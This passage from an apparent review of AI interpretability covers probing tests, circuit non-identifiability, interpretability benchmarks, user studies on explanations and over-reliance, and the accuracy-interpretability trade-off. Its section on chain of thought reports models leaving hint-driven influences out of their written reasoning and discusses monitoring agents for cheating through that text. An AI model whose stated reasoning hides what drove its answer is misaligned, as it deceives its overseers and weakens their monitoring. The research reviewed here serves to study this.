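The paper therefore proposes comparing the real model with B random copies instead of with guessing. If the method scores at least as well on k of those copies as on the real model, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe:

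- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Locations of places in a small Pythia model.** A probe could already predict much of the variation in latitude and longitude from the vectors that represent the words before the first layer (R² of about 0.45). Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, and the last trained layers did significantly better than that.

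The test measures what BERT's trained layers add to the words, which already contain much of the information about grammar. The other layers may therefore contain this information too, despite these results.

### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that researchers often group together as fragility. Estimation error means the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or on an uncorrected search through many possibilities. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, a plain weighted sum cannot reproduce the loan model's scores. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed, as when a probe shows that a layer contains information about arrears and researchers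 conclude that the model uses it.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with random copies of the network reveal many of the mismatches. Non-identifiability is the hardest problem to fix, and it has two sources. *Underspecification* arises when the data are consistent with many explanations. It mainly affects probes, attributions and autoencoders, and limiting the complexity of explanations helps. *Overdetermination* arises when several pathways in the network could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects experiments on a model's internals, and the remedy is to run more varied experiments.

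The paper's example of overdetermination also applies to a model that reads loan letters. Suppose two internal parts, A and B, each switch on when a letter mentions arrears, and the model refuses the loan if either is on. Either part alone is enough for the model to make every correct decision, with the other permanently off. Someone looking for the circuit could therefore report A, B or both, and preferring the smallest circuit would not help them choose between A and B.

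Interventions show which circuit is correct. If A is forced on while the model reads a letter that does not mention arrears, the model refuses the loan. If B were the whole circuit, the model would approve it. Forcing B on rules out A as the whole circuit in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both. This example is small enough to show which interventions are needed. In a large network, pathways may substitute for each other only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiments would distinguish them.

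The proposed remedy treats an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer specified questions about the network. Researchers declare the questions, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure of error. An explanation e then has the expected error

L(e) = E[ D( network's answer to q, e's answer to q ) ]

where q is a question drawn from the declared set and D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers should report how large the error of the best explanation is, how uncertain the result is, and how it compares with results from random networks. If several explanations tie, they should report all of them. None of this prevents researchers from declaring questions that favour the explanation they like, but readers could at least see that they had done so. Shanklin and colleagues' demand that people justify their choice of faithfulness test has the same purpose.

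### How many circuits fit one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured non-identifiability in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and it computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found that 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

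They then tried to interpret each circuit by reading its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, and both algorithms fitted perfectly.

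Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five, and no network had only one. Part of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. But two different algorithms that both fit perfectly do conflict. Méloux and colleagues also found that networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than a toy network. Nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears in language models, which are too large to search exhaustively.

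*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work on larger models in which paraphrasing the prompts for the same behaviour led to markedly different circuits. A more serious problem is theoretical. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complicated. A sufficiently powerful translation can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but that assumes that networks store concepts linearly.

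### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks compare methods by giving them all the same tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on Google's open Gemma models, using 500 concepts. Detection means recognising from the model's activations whether a text contains a concept, with a score of 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect performance. Steering means making the model include the concept in a fluent and relevant answer, which a language model grades from 0 to 2.

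| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting steered the model best, followed by fine-tuning (further training). The linear probe was nearly the best at detecting concepts but one of the worst at steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept does not necessarily control it. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well as the best methods, without using the model's internals. A high detection score on this data is therefore weak evidence that a method has explained anything about the network.

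The sparse autoencoders lagged in both tests, partly because they relied on automatically written labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled entries by matching them with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. Steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computation, but remained behind prompting. The result shows that some entries are good controls. However, Jørgensen and Hansen filtered out entries unlikely to steer well and kept only the 50 best matches, which is easier than finding an entry for a concept that somebody else has chosen. They also point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting also doesn't show how the model carries out those instructions.

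Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, tested explanations more directly. One part asks which method finds the best circuits for tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A circuit's faithfulness is

f = [ m(circuit) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(model) − m(nothing) ]

where m is the gap in support between two possible answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced by its activations from a contrasting input. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best method overall, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, scored between 0.00 and 0.22 depending on the model and task.

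Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit. The gradient method's two versions scored 0.71 and 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect. Measuring each connection's effect exactly scored 0.28, worse than random, although it should be more accurate. The exact method is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss pathways that can substitute for each other.

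The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can locate a particular step in the model's reasoning. Adding 17 + 25 in columns requires carrying a one. If the model adds this way, and researchers copy the supposed "carry" activations from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, into its run on 17 + 25, it should answer 32 instead of 42. A supervised method called distributed alignment search did best overall, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary units. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even the best method found a "carry" that behaved as predicted only 65% of the time in the best layer, so either the methods missed the step or the model does not add that way.

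*SAEBench* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders on measures that include reconstruction, ease of description, concept detection and editing. Korznikov and colleagues name BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the leading designs. Most *SAEBench* measures clearly separated autoencoders trained on a real model from those trained on a random one, unlike the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied. Both kinds beat a baseline that read the model's units directly, which seems to contradict *MIB*. The results probably differ because *MIB* let its methods select any number of units, while a test that allows only a few favours autoencoders if the model spreads a concept over many units.

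Across the benchmarks, labelled examples help and sparse autoencoders have no general advantage over simpler methods. There is no single ranking of methods, because detecting a concept, controlling it and finding the circuit that uses it are different tasks. The leading methods have also changed in newer contests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on *MIB*, reports that combining several methods and dropping unstable components improved circuits, and that non-linear methods made large gains at locating reasoning steps. Sutter and colleagues' proof is a reason to treat those gains cautiously, because a good match reveals less about the network when the translation is more flexible.

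*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a later stage of the work, in which an AI agent explains what the parts of a circuit do. The benchmark uses networks built to follow known programs, so the agent's explanations can be compared with a correct answer. Networks that learned their circuits in training still have no such answer.

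### Whether a chain of thought explains the answer

A language model's chain of thought may not accurately explain its answer, although it looks like the explanation that all these methods are meant to produce. Even when the written steps influence the answer, they may omit something else that influenced it, and some of them may make no difference.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought omits influences on its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. For example, a model reading loan letters might switch from approval to refusal after someone adds that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. If its reasoning then discusses only income, it has left out the reason for the switch.

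Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In experiments summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted in a crucial step, the model probably did not depend on that step. The same text can pass these experiments and fail the hint test, because reasoning that determines the answer can still hide why the model reasoned that way.

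Results for the reasoning models of 2025 are mixed. *Lie to Me* reports that QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the study used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users. On 445 logic puzzles, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How faithful the model appeared therefore depended on which kind of hint was used.

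An explanation that omits a helpful hint may still be faithful if the model would have reached the same answer without the hint. But the gap is too large for a single percentage to describe how faithful DeepSeek-R1's explanations are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more critical of such explanations in general, noting that many plausible stories can justify the same behaviour afterwards.

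Some researchers reply that this sets the wrong standard. In the title of a 2025 post cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at the evaluation group METR say that chain of thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness.'" Someone monitoring an AI agent for cheating needs the text to reveal cheating when it happens, not to give a full account of every influence on the agent. This argument is most plausible for tasks that the model cannot do without writing down intermediate steps, because a complicated plan then has to appear in the text. A model can easily use a passing hint without mentioning it, because the hint needs no working out.

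If this is right, hint tests understate how useful the reasoning text is for monitoring. But while a written plan to cheat is a good reason to stop the agent, harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### One true mechanism or a useful model

Much of the disagreement about these tests comes from different ideas of what an explanation is for. Some researchers think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as explaining how a model transforms and combines information across its layers to produce behaviour. For researchers who want the one true account, 85 perfect circuits are a serious problem because at most one can be correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the evidence must first be able to single out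 one algorithm, though it does not reject the goal of finding it.

Others judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics objected that the method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered that the resulting explanation still let them predict and manipulate the model. On this view, several explanations can be acceptable at once, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but give the same predictions.

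One weakness of the comparison with physics is that the two formulations of mechanics agree in every case, while two circuits that match a network on the tested inputs may disagree on new ones. Someone who only wants to fix a known fault can test the fix and ignore the difference between the circuits, but someone who wants assurance about how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations cannot, because the rival explanations may make different predictions there.

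## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation is useful to someone only if it changes what they can do, such as catch a wrong recommendation, repair a faulty model or work out how to get a loan. A loan officer could receive an accurate explanation of the lender's model and still make the same decisions. Usefulness differs from satisfaction, which is how much people like an explanation, and from trust, which is their attitude to the system. A questionnaire can measure satisfaction and trust, but to measure usefulness, researchers have to compare what people do with and without the explanation.

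Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had lay people rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. The ratings show which styles people value, but those styles may not be useful. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications with an AI's help. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other styles, but counterfactuals, unlike feature attributions, seem to have made their decisions more accurate.

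### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three ways to evaluate explanations:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses experts and their real task. A lender might test whether its loan officers catch more bad recommendations with an explanation than without one. This gives the strongest evidence but costs the most.
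- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses lay people and a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given case (forward simulation), or say what would have to change to produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Researchers compute a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model or a faithfulness score. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

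An explanation can do well on one simplified task and badly on another. On the loan model, local sensitivity correctly predicts the refused applicant's score after one improvement, and the Shapley values correctly predict it after both. Local sensitivity is therefore better for forward simulation of single changes. It is worse for counterfactual simulation, because it predicts a score of only 0.5 after both improvements, which would lead the applicant to give up on a loan they could have got.

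Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions about real tasks from simplified ones. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither proxy tasks nor participants' own ratings predicted how well people made the actual decisions.

### What researchers and practitioners do

Most machine-learning research on explanations does not involve users. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, and the same share included a user study. These figures are rough. A language model sorted the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own on only 22 of the 25 they checked by hand. That 12% error rate is larger than the reported share of papers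 with user studies. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen had chosen their explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Four had run user studies, while eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part.

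Users can also be wrong about whether they have understood an explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), planted faults in census data about income and watched 11 data scientists each examine a model trained on it. Six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Five used SHAP to explain a more complex model.

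| Planted fault | Data scientists who found it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average age | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used to make current predictions | 10 of 11 |

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense, though experienced data scientists did this less. All 11 people the researchers watched had a tool, so nobody knows whether they would have found more or fewer faults without one.

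### Seeing inside a simple model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether a simple, visible model helps lay people make better judgements. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and the screen either showed or hid its coefficients. The predictions were the same in each version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

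People who saw the two-feature model and its coefficients were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

Visible coefficients also made a serious error harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

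The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. A warning about the unusual combination of rooms essentially removed the difference in the fourth experiment. Both results fit the researchers' suggestion that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment.

The study tested one linear model on one task, and experts might behave differently. Seeing the coefficients hindered people who were judging individual apartments, but it helped the researchers work out which apartments the model would misprice.

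### Explanations and the accuracy of teams

Researchers had reported in many experiments that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people, and would have done better alone than the people did with its help (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020). In one experiment, people working alone correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive. People with the AI's help classified 75% correctly, and the AI alone classified 87% correctly.

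In such an experiment, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of yes-or-no cases, and an explanation raises the rate at which people accept its advice by d, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their accuracy changes by

pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

Suppose an AI's advice on questions with two possible answers is right 87% of the time, and explanations make people follow it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, although they have not become better at judging the advice. If the advice is right only half the time, their accuracy does not change.

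Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. People who saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted scored 88%.

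No explanation helped people significantly more than the confidence figure did on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanation. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show. On the book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes.

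### Over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance in the usual way, as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate. Newer experiments have found the same problem with explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change.

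Explanations can also fail to correct the opposite error, rejecting good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence rose over the course of the task. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so following it more often would probably have helped.

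*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which explanations had a small benefit. They raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and overruling wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

One reason for these weak results is that many people barely read explanations. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which students would drop out of university. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it. This was the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after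 they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

People seem to make the effort to read an explanation when it is worthwhile. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a loan officer can check "refused because of an unpaid bill in March" against the payment record in a minute, but an attribution of 0.4 to arrears gives the officer nothing to look up. The same paper describes an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, whereas links to sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

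Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues report that Buçinca's group found this and two similar designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. This is another reason not to judge usefulness by satisfaction.

People may also need to learn when the AI is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. That meta-analysis had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that explanations did not change this. The reanalysis separated studies that gave participants the right answer after each case from those that did not. Among results with explanations,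 teams without this feedback scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner working alone, while teams with it scored 0.30 above.

The second figure is based on only 24 results, and its credible interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. Bansal and colleagues also gave feedback after each review, and their teams did better than either partner alone, with or without explanations. Feedback may make explanations more useful, but an experiment would have to vary both feedback and explanations to show it.

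### How much an explanation could help

An experiment that finds no benefit is hard to interpret unless researchers know how much benefit was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to calculate this. Researchers specify a decision, the facts that determine which choice is right, and the value of each outcome. They then calculate the average result R for an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the available information relates to those facts, and compare three quantities:

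theoretical value = R(case details) − R(no details)

human-complementary value = R(case details) − R(people's unaided decisions)

behavioural value = people's result with the explanation − their result without it

In the second line, "unaided" means without the explanation, and the ideal decision-maker sees only what people decided.

To illustrate the calculation with the loan model, suppose that its score is the true probability of repayment, that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and that a decision is right if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Without any details, the lender does best to refuse everybody, which is right 60% of the time. With the details, the lender does best to approve only applicants with sufficient income and no arrears, which is right 80% of the time, so the theoretical value is 20 percentage points.

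Suppose a loan officer ignores income and approves every applicant who has no arrears. This policy is right 70% of the time and the best policy is right 80% of the time, so an explanation could add at most 10 percentage points. If it raises the officer's accuracy to 72%, its behavioural value is 2 points, a fifth of what was possible. No explanation could improve the accuracy of an officer who already followed the best policy.

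Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the case details and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both, so the theoretical value does not depend on which explanation people receive. Such an explanation can help real people only because they do not extract everything from the details on their own.

Guo and colleagues applied the test to an earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews and to Bansal and colleagues' experiments on beer and book reviews. People had been poor at spotting deceptive reviews, so they had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than information about the model, such as closer reading.

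On beer and book reviews, the effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Almost none of the explanations added information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their test would have predicted this result before the experiment.

They also applied the test to sparse autoencoders. A simulated auditor used the entries most active in a model to judge whether its training data had included toxic comments. Three entries contained nearly all the useful information, but the auditor used only part of it. Because the auditor was a language model, this demonstrates the method but does not show how well people would do.

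### What a null result means

If the theoretical or human-complementary value is close to zero, a null result is no evidence against the explanation, because no explanation could have helped. With the beer and book reviews, however, even the best teams made mistakes on reviews that the researchers had chosen for being unambiguous, so closer reading could still have improved their scores. The explanations added almost no new information, but they might have drawn attention to an overlooked sentence. The result therefore counts against these explanations on this task, but it is weak evidence about harder tasks.

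A null result is stronger evidence against an explanation when people had room to improve and the explanation contained what they needed. In the apartment experiments, the coefficients fully described the model, and people would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model. Showing them the coefficients did not get them to do so, which is good evidence that this presentation was useless for that purpose, though training or a different display might work.

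The logic questions also left much room for improvement, since the AI answered only 65% correctly. But a researcher had adapted the explanations from a test preparation book and written arguments for all the other options, including wrong ones, so the explanations did not describe how the AI had reached its answers. Their failure is evidence against giving people plausible arguments, but it leaves open whether a faithful account of the AI's reasoning would have helped.

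An explanation can also have an average effect of zero because it helps when the AI's advice is right and does equal harm when the advice is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found. Such an explanation could be useful with a more accurate AI and harmful with a less accurate one. A small study may be too imprecise to detect a worthwhile effect.

The calculation requires cases with known right answers, which are often missing where explanations matter most. A lender, for example, can find out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it approves the application.

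## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

A lender could avoid most of the problems with explanations by using a model that people can understand directly. Anyone can see why the two-feature loan model refused an application by reading its formula, whereas a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model may be unfaithful, uninformative or inconsistent with another explanation. The usual objection is that models this simple make worse predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the conventional view as "the higher the accuracy, the less interpretable".

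How much accuracy interpretable models lose depends mainly on the data. The loss is usually small, and sometimes zero, on tables of meaningful features such as income and overdue debt. Interpretable models often lose accuracy on images and text. The main drawback researchers have measured in interpretable language models is that they need more computing, but nobody knows how large this drawback would be for the biggest models.

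### The argument for a trade-off

The argument has three premises:

1. Requiring a model to be interpretable restricts the class of models to choose from.
2. The best model in a smaller class cannot beat the best model in a larger class that contains it.
3. In practice, the difference between the two is large.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Gambhir and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, gives examples of nested model classes. Scoring systems, which add up a few points, are a special case of linear models, and linear models are a special case of generalised additive models.

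The second premise is a matter of logic. Let F be all the models a lender could use, G the interpretable ones among them, and R(f) the average error of model f on new cases. Then

min { R(g) : g in G } ≥ min { R(f) : f in F }

because every model in G is also in F. The inequality does not apply when neither class contains the other, as with a small neural network and a large decision tree. Nor does it say how big the difference is, and the two sides can be equal.

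The loan model shows how little the difference may matter. Suppose again that its score is the true probability of repayment and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The full formula is readable, but here it can stand in for a more complex model. A lender that allows only additive models has to drop the interaction and refit the remaining weights, and the best formula it can find is

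score = 0.4I + 0.4N

The simpler model gives scores of 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, while the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the average squared error rises from 0.15 to 0.16. But only applicants with sufficient income and no arrears reach the threshold of 0.6, as before, so the lender makes the same decisions.

### Limited and noisy data

The third premise does not follow from the other two, because a lender never has the best model in a class. It has a model fitted to a limited number of past loans, and chance played a part in which of them were repaid. The expected error of a fitted model has three parts:

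error = noise + shortfall of the best model in the class + cost of estimating that model from limited data

The noise is the same for every model. A larger class of models reduces the shortfall but usually increases the estimation error, because there is more to estimate. The table gives the expected squared error in the loan example if the lender has equal numbers of past loans from each kind of applicant and fits the models by least squares.

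| Past loans | Additive model | Model with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 0.171 | 0.165 |
| Unlimited | 0.160 | 0.150 |

With 12 loans, the additive model predicts slightly better even though it has the wrong form. The model with the interaction becomes more accurate at about 15 loans. A real lender has far more loans but also far more to estimate, because 20 features form 190 pairs, and any of these pairs or larger combinations might interact. Whether a flexible model is more accurate therefore depends on how strong the interactions are, how noisy the outcomes are and how much data the lender has, which only experiments can settle for a particular task.

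### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, a US defence research agency, that shows learning methods becoming less explainable as their performance rises. The chart was not generated from data, she notes, and its axes have no units. It is also unclear which methods such a chart should compare. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would not be a fair test of interpretability.

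Rudin's main practical argument is that experiments on a fixed dataset leave out most of what data scientists do. In real projects they look at the results, find mistakes in the data, and try again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from repair tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led to much larger gains, because the team could correct the data and discard false assumptions about where the data came from. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse, with few features.

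The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk is a similar case. Rich Caruana and colleagues later fitted pneumonia data with an additive model, which has a separate term for asthma that doctors can see and remove. Removing it may lower the model's measured accuracy, because the hospital's records show fewer deaths among asthma patients, but it makes the model safer.

Simple models may also lose less accuracy in use than complex ones, because staff have fewer inputs to mistype. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin notes that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is 73%, compared with about 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

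### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist. It rests on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a class of models F and a small tolerance ε,

Rashomon(F, ε) = { f in F : R(f) ≤ min { R(g) : g in F } + ε }

These are all the models whose error is within ε of the best. In the loan example, the smallest possible squared error is 0.15, so with ε = 0.02 the set includes every model with an error of up to 0.17, including the additive model.

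When outcomes are noisy, many different models fit the data almost equally well, so the Rashomon set is large. Simple models are scattered through the model class, so a large set is likely to include at least one, which the lender can use while giving up no more than ε. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, credit Semenova and colleagues with showing that Rashomon sets are large in practice and contain models with quite different structures.

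A large Rashomon set, meaning many models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one, is likely but not certain to contain a simple model, and the inference is weaker for some classes than for others. A neural network's Rashomon set is enormous partly because rearranging its units changes the weights without changing any output, and these copies of the same function do not make a simple one more likely. The argument is strongest for noisy outcomes such as rearrest or loan default, where even the best model is often wrong. It gives little reason to expect a short formula that recognises faces, since people recognise them almost without error and the models that come close to the best may all be complicated.

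Even if a simple model exists, finding it can take more computing time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that those that search explicitly for sparse models took significantly longer to train. They call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax".

When the Rashomon set is large, the reasons for a decision can also depend on which model is used. Madsen and colleagues report earlier findings that a feature's importance varies substantially between models in the set. Two lenders could each use a simple, accurate model and refuse the same applicant on different grounds. Each could state its reasons exactly but could not claim that the data required them.

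### Comparisons on tables

In the best-known comparison, the three-rule CORELS list predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. This is good evidence that courts do not need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and a flexible learning algorithm might have been more accurate. Rudin partly answers this objection by citing studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

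Studies in other fields have found similar results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 tasks from drug research, in which interpretable models lost only a limited amount of accuracy. It also describes work by Bell and colleagues on public-policy data that found no direct trade-off. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) credits the statistician David Hand with an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. That still leaves a gap of up to a tenth, which could matter a great deal in medicine.

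In newer comparisons, interpretable models are less accurate on some datasets but not on others. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to turn its internal patterns into readable features. The network matched all the standard opaque models on two datasets, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. On another, it did slightly worse than XGBoost and random forests. These results may be somewhat favourable, because the developers tested their own method and had an incentive to make it look good.

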